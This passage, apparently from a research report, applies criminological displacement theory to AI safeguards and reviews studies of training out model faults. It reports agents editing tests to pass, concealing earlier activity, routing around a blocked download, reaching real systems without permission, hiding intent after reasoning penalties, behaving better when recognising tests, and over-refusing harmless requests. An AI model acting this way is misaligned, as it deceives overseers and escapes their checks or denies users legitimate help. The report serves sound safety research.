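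### Ten faults, separately and together

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, looked for ways to correct ten faults. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the training methods and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a small open-weight model. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated

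gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1. The score for each fault is the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on several benchmarks, so a method that leaves any one of them unimproved gets no credit for that fault.

The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking). For all ten faults, the best method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. This is diffusion only in a narrow sense, because the unseen benchmark measured the same fault.

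The benefits did not always spread even that far. In one test, the agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that a model processes. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 69% on an unseen one, but it closed only 2% on another and worsened results on a third. When agents worked on single jailbreak benchmarks, the winning methods made almost no difference, on average, to results on the others.

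Chen and colleagues measured one harmful side effect, the refusal of harmless requests. A model can score well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing nearly everything. On one benchmark, the methods they rejected for excessive refusal closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those they accepted, so a developer who looked only at the jailbreak score would have chosen the rejected methods. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

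Chen and colleagues acknowledge that correcting one fault can also worsen another. The main benchmarks could not measure how often this happened, because they scored each method only on the fault it targeted and on general ability. In a later experiment, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 therefore tried to correct all ten faults at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the faults, increased refusals of harmless requests or made the model more likely to recognise a test.

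After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best method closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. It is therefore possible to correct these faults together without making any of the ten significantly worse. But some attempts had unwanted side effects, and the best one's success doesn't show how common such effects are. The experiment also would not detect displacement to a fault outside the ten.

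### Side effects that look like displacement

Chen and colleagues give consistency training as an example of a correction that can make faults worse. This training encourages a model to give similar answers when a user rewords or repeats a question. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven versions of it on 108 models that they had trained to have particular faults. Reward hacking and emergent misalignment generally fell, but sycophancy generally rose. The two versions that worked best against reward hacking reduced it in 80% of runs, while none of the seven reduced sycophancy in more than 42%.

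Some versions generate several answers and train the model on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that this increases misalignment if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be misaligned. For example, suppose 20% of a model's answers are misaligned and it picks the highest-scoring of three. The chosen answer will be misaligned 49% of the time if misaligned answers always score higher than the others, but only 0.8% of the time if they always score lower. In the experiments, however, much of the reduction in some faults came from retraining models on their own answers, even without selecting by score.

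The rise in sycophancy was a side effect but not displacement, because the models that became more sycophantic were not the ones in which reward hacking fell. A developer who used such a method on a model with both faults might see one fall and the other rise, and wrongly conclude that the harm had moved from one to the other.

*Beacon* (2025) describes a similar result as a "whack-a-mole" effect. In one small model, a user's emotional framing caused 62.5% of the sycophancy errors. When the researchers told the model to ignore that framing, a different kind of error made up 31% of sycophancy errors. But accuracy also fell from 88% to 79%, and errors from emotional framing rose from 7.5% of all answers to about 15%. The instruction did not reduce the errors it targeted, so there was no prevented harm that could have been displaced.

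### When a model recognises the test

A correction may also teach a model to behave well only when it recognises a test. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise and 2% of those it does. If it recognises 20% of the tests, the measured rate is 8.4%. If safety training raises that share to 80%, the measured rate falls to 3.6%, even though the model's behaviour outside tests hasn't improved.

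This problem matters for work such as the 2025 research on training against covert actions by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Ordinary training for capability can also make a model better at recognising tests. If capability training alone had raised recognition to three fifths in the example, the measured rate would have fallen to 5.2% without any safety training. To separate the two effects, researchers need a comparison model that had the same capability training but not the safety training.

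Experiments also suggest that penalising what a model reveals in its visible reasoning can hide misbehaviour without ending it.

### Influence between agents

When several AI agents work together, correcting one may affect the others. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) tested how a teammate's message changes an agent's behaviour. They set up 420 teams, each with three agents running the same model, and gave every agent a coding task it could not complete honestly. For example, one test expected 1900 to be a leap year, although the instructions required the correct rule. They counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests or submitted code that passed the incorrect one.

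A scripted fourth agent then posted one of two messages or stayed silent. In one message it admitted cheating and claimed that everyone did the same. In the other it described leaving the test failing and reporting the problem. Ozer and colleagues assigned these conditions at random.

| Model | Cheated with a silent peer | With an honest peer | With a cheating peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
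| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% |

Both messages had statistically significant effects, but DeepSeek alone accounts for about two thirds of the fall with an honest peer. Timing explains some of the differences. In 86% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol agents had written code that passed the incorrect test before the fourth agent posted, and none of them read its message.

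Agents cheated 10.5 percentage points less often with an honest peer than with a cheating one. If retraining could make a cheating teammate honest, it would prevent about 0.3 cases of cheating among the other three agents, in addition to the teammate's own. That would be a diffusion of benefits equal to about 30% of the direct effect. The estimate may not apply to teams that combine different models, because the honest peer did not reduce cheating in a smaller set of such teams.

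Justifications for cheating spread as well. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal after the cheating peer's message, compared with 3.4% when the peer was silent.

Ozer and colleagues also told half the teams that a human auditor would read their chat. All agents had been instructed not to discuss their tasks, but the warning raised the share that did from 3.2% to 6.3%. Most of these posts pointed out the faulty test, so the agents may have used the chat to report problems. Cheating in the code was 3 to 8 percentage points lower in the warned teams, although the warning covered only the chat. This resembles the fall in crime in the University of Surrey car park that the cameras didn't cover. But Ozer and colleagues label the comparison exploratory, and the difference may be due to chance.

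The messages affected agents during a single task and did not retrain them. The trial therefore shows that behaviour can spread within a team, but not that the spread would last.

### Incidents read through criminology

Experiments can compare agents that receive a message or correction with agents that don't, but incident reports rarely allow this. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) coded 18 incidents in which AI agents broke a rule, excluding human misuse, and compared them with 11 families of criminological theory. In several incidents, agents reached real computer systems during cyber tests. In one of these, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

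They distinguish three levels of claim. Structural correspondence means events fit the pattern a theory describes. Explanatory plausibility means the theory explains them at least as well as its rivals. Causal support requires evidence that distinguishes the theory from those rivals. For example, if an agent tries a second server after the first refuses a download, the events fit the pattern of displacement. Causal support would require further runs in which the first server allowed the download and the agent did not try the second.

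Lemieux and Abouzeid identify three "displacement-like sequences" and claim only that they correspond to displacement in structure. In the first, OpenAI's repair of a software repository erased a shared message board, and agents rebuilt it four days later. In the second, somebody challenged an agent, and it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. In the third, a security service blocked a download, and an agent fetched the same file from a less protected server.

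The download fits displacement best, because the agent turned to a substitute soon after the block. However, the file was public, so there was little harm to displace. The message board resembles a booter that returns after a takedown, but OpenAI rebuilt the repository after an outage and may not have been trying to remove the board. The edited history is concealment, which can make harm harder to detect but doesn't show that blocked harm reappeared.

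Lemieux and Abouzeid accept that technical explanations fit much of the record equally well. Reward hacking explains the Hugging Face intrusion at least as well as strain theory, which holds that people break rules when they cannot reach a goal by legitimate means. Faulty test environments and unclear permissions could explain why agents in the cyber tests reached real systems. Agents that shared a message board may have learned from one another or behaved alike because they ran the same model. The trial by Ozer and colleagues makes learning more plausible because they chose the messages at random, but it can't show what happened in these incidents.

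The study is also limited to incidents that somebody noticed and that somebody, most often the developer, disclosed. In two of OpenAI's cases, monitoring covered only 20% of samples, and Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents. Only the UK AI Security Institute reported how many runs it had examined. It found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%.

This selection can bias the evidence on displacement in either direction. An agent that stops when a safeguard blocks it rarely causes a reportable incident, so the published record could look much the same whether half of all blocked agents tried another route or only one in a thousand did. But an agent that switches to an unmonitored route won't appear in the record either.

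Lemieux and Abouzeid call displacement predictable and recommend accounting for it after every countermeasure. Their 18 selected cases don't show that it is predictable, but the recommendation is sensible if the accounting includes a control. A developer could run the same tasks with one route open and with it closed, and compare how often agents use the other routes. These runs would also show how many agents stop instead of taking another route.

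## Which measured patterns plausibly carry over to AI

AI companies have almost no evaluations of whether misuse moves elsewhere when they block it, so they must reason from other fields, such as policing, where there are dozens of such evaluations for burglary. In a review of Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran notes that arguments by analogy are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, and that people therefore tend to use them for subjects they don't yet understand well.

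### What has to match

Two things can be very similar and still make a bad analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembles Antarctica more closely today than it did then. But cold makes life less likely, so the closer resemblance doesn't make life more likely on Mars today than it was then.

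The philosopher Bartha proposes a two-part test for analogies. First, the known similarities must be clearly connected to the result in the field that supplies the evidence. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new field, with no critical difference between the two. We can infer little from the similarity between a burglar who tries another street and a blocked user who tries another chatbot until we know why some burglars move and others give up.

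The balloon analogy often fails this test. Physicists once learned a lot by treating heat as a fluid, until they discovered that heat is not conserved. The philosopher Mary Hesse argued that this discovery made the analogy unacceptable, because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow. The balloon analogy fails for coca in the same way, because total cultivation is not constant.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes between showing that a claim deserves investigation and giving it a probability. Most of the analogies below can only show that a claim deserves investigation, and none of them justifies a numerical probability.

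### Six conditions

The human evidence suggests five conditions that affect how much harm moves. They are not equally well supported.

- **Close substitutes.** This has the best evidence, because the new OxyContin pill did less good in states where heroin was easy to buy.
- **Switching cost.** Drug dealers were much more likely to carry on after Operation Onymous if they already had an account on a surviving market, though greater commitment may explain part of the difference.
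- **Lasting motive.** This fits the contrast between household gas and OxyContin, but the dealers in Jersey City needed money and still mostly stayed put. A lasting motive seems to make displacement possible without making it likely.
- **Replaceable supply.** This matters when the blocked person was selling something. New booters soon made up for closed ones, whereas poppy growers outside Afghanistan replaced only a small part of the lost crop in three years.
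- **Visible protection.** Thieves who could tell which cars had trackers stole others, and thieves who couldn't tell stole fewer cars.

The sixth condition is whether anyone can detect the movement. This determines how far a low estimate can be trusted, but it doesn't change how much harm moves.

### Five AI cases

| | Casual misuse | Skilled criminals | State-backed groups | One developer pauses | One fault trained out |
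|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting motive? | Often not | Usually | Yes | Yes, among rivals and customers | Training may still reward cheating |
| Close substitute? | Other chatbots, which may also refuse | Open-weight models, older tools | Self-hosted and domestic models | Rivals' models | Other ways to score well |
| Switching cost | Low for a chatbot, high for a self-hosted model | Moderate | Small for their budgets | Low for most customers | Low if the model already cheats in other ways |
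| Replaceable supply? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, if rivals are short of chips | Does not apply |
| Visible measure? | Refusals are, monitoring is less so | As for casual users | As for casual users | Yes | Sometimes, if the model recognises tests |
| Detectable movement? | Rarely | Rarely | Very rarely | Launches are, but not their causes | Yes, for faults that someone tests |
| Closest human evidence | Customers of closed booters | Drug dealers after Operation Onymous | Hostage-takers after airport metal detectors | Carbon leakage | Burglars who lost access to the backs of houses |
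| Expected displacement | Some, but well short of all | Substantial | Most of it, perhaps after a delay | Some, and more in a longer pause | More of other faults or fewer, depending on the correction |
| Confidence | Moderate | Moderate on direction, low on amount | Low to moderate | Low | Low from human evidence, higher from experiments |

Among AI users, casual users have the closest match in the human studies. Like them, booter customers had little skill and paid small sums for a hosted service. Most did not follow the closed booters to their new addresses. The main difference is that a legal chatbot is much easier to find than an illegal booter, which should increase displacement. But the next chatbot may also refuse, and beginners have trouble finding and running the altered open-weight models that Mai and colleagues found most helpful.

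A ban may make little difference to skilled criminals. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of how cybercriminals adopt AI, concludes that generative AI has not significantly lowered the skill needed to enter cybercrime or seriously disrupted its business models. If so, a ban prevents little harm, and a criminal who goes back to older tools loses little. This may be changing, as suggested by Anthropic's reports of cases in which AI did much of an attacker's work. As AI becomes more useful to criminals, a ban can prevent more harm, but criminals also have more reason to look for a substitute.

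Like hostage-takers, state-backed groups are organised and have planned aims and several ways to pursue them. But the evidence on hostage-takers is weak, and the Chinese operators who kept using ChatGPT show that not all state-backed groups switch readily.

Both main channels of carbon leakage have counterparts when an AI developer pauses. Customers can switch to a rival's model, as builders switch to foreign cement. The paused developer may also need fewer chips, which makes chips cheaper for its rivals, just as a carbon cap makes oil cheaper for countries outside it. If chipmakers already sell everything they can make, the earlier formula implies that rivals will use all the chips the pause frees. The developer can close the second channel by using its chips for safety research.

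Measured carbon leakage rates are also a poor guide to AI for two reasons. AI developers learn from the leader and may slow down when it does, whereas foreign kilns can keep burning fuel without copying European ones. The leakage rates also come from years of modest carbon prices, while AI pauses so far have lasted days or weeks.

For a fault trained out of a model, the human evidence adds little more than the idea of checking for other faults afterward. Experiments on models are more informative, and suggest that other faults may grow if training still rewards them, or shrink if the correction reaches a cause they share with the original fault.

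### Averages and rare catastrophes

Most of the crime evidence concerns common offences, while some AI safeguards exist to prevent a disaster that may never have happened before. If researchers followed 300 people whom a safeguard blocked and none caused a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, by the usual rule that the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of people observed. No realistic study would include enough people to rule out a rate of one in a million.

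This objection is right about displacement shares, but the human evidence is still useful. The people most likely to attempt a catastrophe have lasting motives, so they should be compared with the most committed offenders, such as the dealers who sold on several cryptomarkets, rather than with the average offender. For catastrophic misuse, it is safer to assume that determined people will look for a substitute and to assess how good it is.

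When an attack has many steps, switching to a slightly worse model can greatly reduce its chance of success. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and the attacker has a 90% chance of completing each one with the best model but only 80% with the substitute. The chance of completing all ten falls from 35% to 11%. If every attacker switches, the displacement share is 100% measured by attempts but only 31% measured by expected successes.

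Attackers can often try again. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99% with the best model and 68% with the substitute. Forcing attackers to use a weaker substitute therefore protects more when each attempt is expensive or likely to get them caught.

### Software copies quickly

A burglar has to learn a new street for himself, but one person can publish a working jailbreak and thousands can use it the same day. Estimates of displacement from burglary may therefore be too low for AI, and displacement may appear much sooner than it does in burglary.

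Some booters (services that sell denial-of-service attacks) were back online within a day of being shut down, but without most of their customers. Copying software is fast, but people still have to hear about the copy, trust it and make it work. A company can also correct a hosted model for all its users at once, though it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Autonomous agents may remove much of the remaining delay. If an agent can find, install and test a substitute by itself, the effort a casual user needs to switch falls towards that of a skilled user. The table's expected displacement for casual misuse would then be too low, and older data on human behaviour could not show by how much.

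### Optimisation is not choice

Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, questions whether theories of human crime can explain how AI agents interact. He concentrates on theories in which people learn crime from those around them. These theories presuppose something like agency, intention and an ability to learn from others. He argues that machine learning is statistical and non-conscious, and is designed to optimise rather than to make meaning. An agent has no guilt or empathy to restrain it, and agents might imitate each other much faster and on a much larger scale than people do.

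Campedelli also does not think that training on human writing guarantees human-like behaviour, because each generation of models may drift further from people as developers use more AI-written text. That argument applies only if developers train on too little human data, which they can try to avoid. His other points would hold even if they succeeded.

The objection is weak in four of the five cases, because people decide whether to switch chatbots, hire hackers or buy from a rival. It is much stronger for trained models and for agents acting by themselves. Lemieux and Abouzeid suggest that theories about opportunity and control apply to AI agents more readily than theories about emotion or social bonds, because the first kind can explain an event without assuming anything about motive.

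Even so, blocked AI agents might try other routes more often than blocked people do. Some burglars took a setback as bad luck and gave up for the day. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, single agents worked on their tasks for roughly 10 to 34 hours. Lemieux and Abouzeid contrast this persistence with the impulsiveness that one theory of human crime predicts. However, these are selected incidents, and some agents stopped.

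Lemieux and Abouzeid also compare AI training with restrictive deterrence, in which offenders respond to the threat of punishment by changing how they offend instead of stopping. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), penalising a model for "bad thoughts" in its visible reasoning led it to hide its intent and keep misbehaving. The outcomes look alike, but nobody has shown they have the same cause. Under Bartha's test, the comparison justifies checking for hidden misbehaviour after such a penalty, but not predicting how much there will be.

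### Choosing the flattering field

Both supporters and opponents of AI safeguards can mislead while describing their evidence accurately. Supporters can cite hot spots policing, where nearby areas benefited slightly on average, and opponents can cite OxyContin, where other deaths replaced nearly all of those prevented.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a clearly superior rival analogy can defeat an argument from analogy. Anyone who offers an analogy should therefore name the best rival and say which conditions favour their own. For example, someone who compares a refusal to the change in household gas must explain why the user's motive will pass or why the available substitutes won't meet the user's need. If a capable open-weight model is already running on the user's computer, OxyContin is the better comparison.

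This discipline helps but leaves a lot of room for judgment. Six conditions that can each be present or absent give 64 combinations, far more than the number of well-measured cases, so the table above is even easier to fit to known results than the earlier comparison of natural experiments. The remedy is again to predict the displacement before a safeguard takes effect and then measure it.

### A trial with blocked users

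Companies often introduce safeguards in stages, and they could use the stages as an experiment. Suppose a company develops a stricter filter against romance scams. It could apply the filter first to a randomly chosen half of its suspected scammers, and to the other half three months later. Existing safeguards would stay in place for everyone in the meantime. Other companies would count suspected scams by the same people on their own services, matching them through encrypted payment or device details.

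If the early group runs 600 fewer scam sessions than the late group on the first company's service and 150 more on the others, the displacement share is 25%. This is a minimum, because the companies can't see scams run with open-weight models or without AI. They should also score a sample of sessions by likely harm, in case the scams that moved were the most harmful ones.

The company would have to assign people rather than accounts to the groups, as far as it can tell which accounts belong to the same person. Otherwise a scammer with 29 accounts could move his work from a filtered account to an unfiltered one. That would raise activity in the late group and make the filter look more effective than it was, just as a police operation looks more effective than it was when crime moves into the control area.

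The trial would need about 12,500 people to detect a change of 0.05 standard deviations on other services, according to the formula used for Bogotá and if earlier behaviour does not predict later behaviour. With only the 832 accounts that Anthropic studied for malicious cyber activity, it could detect only a change of at least about 0.19 standard deviations, even if each account belonged to a different person. Fraud and spam are therefore more practical subjects than hacking. The design is unsuitable for biological weapons, because cases are rare and it would be wrong to delay a safeguard to create a control group.

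Researchers could also look for harm outside the participating companies with an interrupted time series, which compares trends before and after an event. *Unintentional Consequences* (2025) uses this method to study cybercrime-related behaviour for about a year on either side of the introduction of generative AI models. Researchers could apply it to victims' reports of scams and downloads of altered models around the date of the new filter. A rise in downloads might have other causes, so they should compare it with downloads of similar models that still refuse criminal requests.

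### An experiment with trained models

Unlike criminologists, developers can make identical copies of the subject they are studying. They could continue training several copies of one model with a penalty for one kind of cheating, and train several more for the same time without the penalty as controls.

Suppose the control copies cheat in the targeted way in 30% of attempts and in other ways in 10%, while the penalised copies do so in 5% and 20%. The penalty has cut targeted cheating by 25 percentage points and raised other cheating by 10, so the displacement share is 40%. A separate team should write some of the tests and keep them secret until training ends, so that the developers can't fix only the faults they know will be tested. The team should also check how often each copy recognises a test.

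To test the role of substitutes, the developers could leave several other ways to cheat the grader in half the copies of each group and remove most of them in the other half. If close substitutes matter for models as they seemed to for OxyContin users, the displacement share should be higher where more ways to cheat remain. The developers could also use the earlier formula, *b* ÷ (*b* + *h*), to predict the share before training. If other forms of cheating start at 10% and honest solutions at 30%, the predicted share is 25%.

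Each group would need several independent training runs, because two runs from the same starting point can turn out differently. Small open-weight models would make this affordable for academic researchers, but larger models may cheat in ways that small ones can't. A developer would therefore have to repeat the comparison on a model similar to the one it plans to release.
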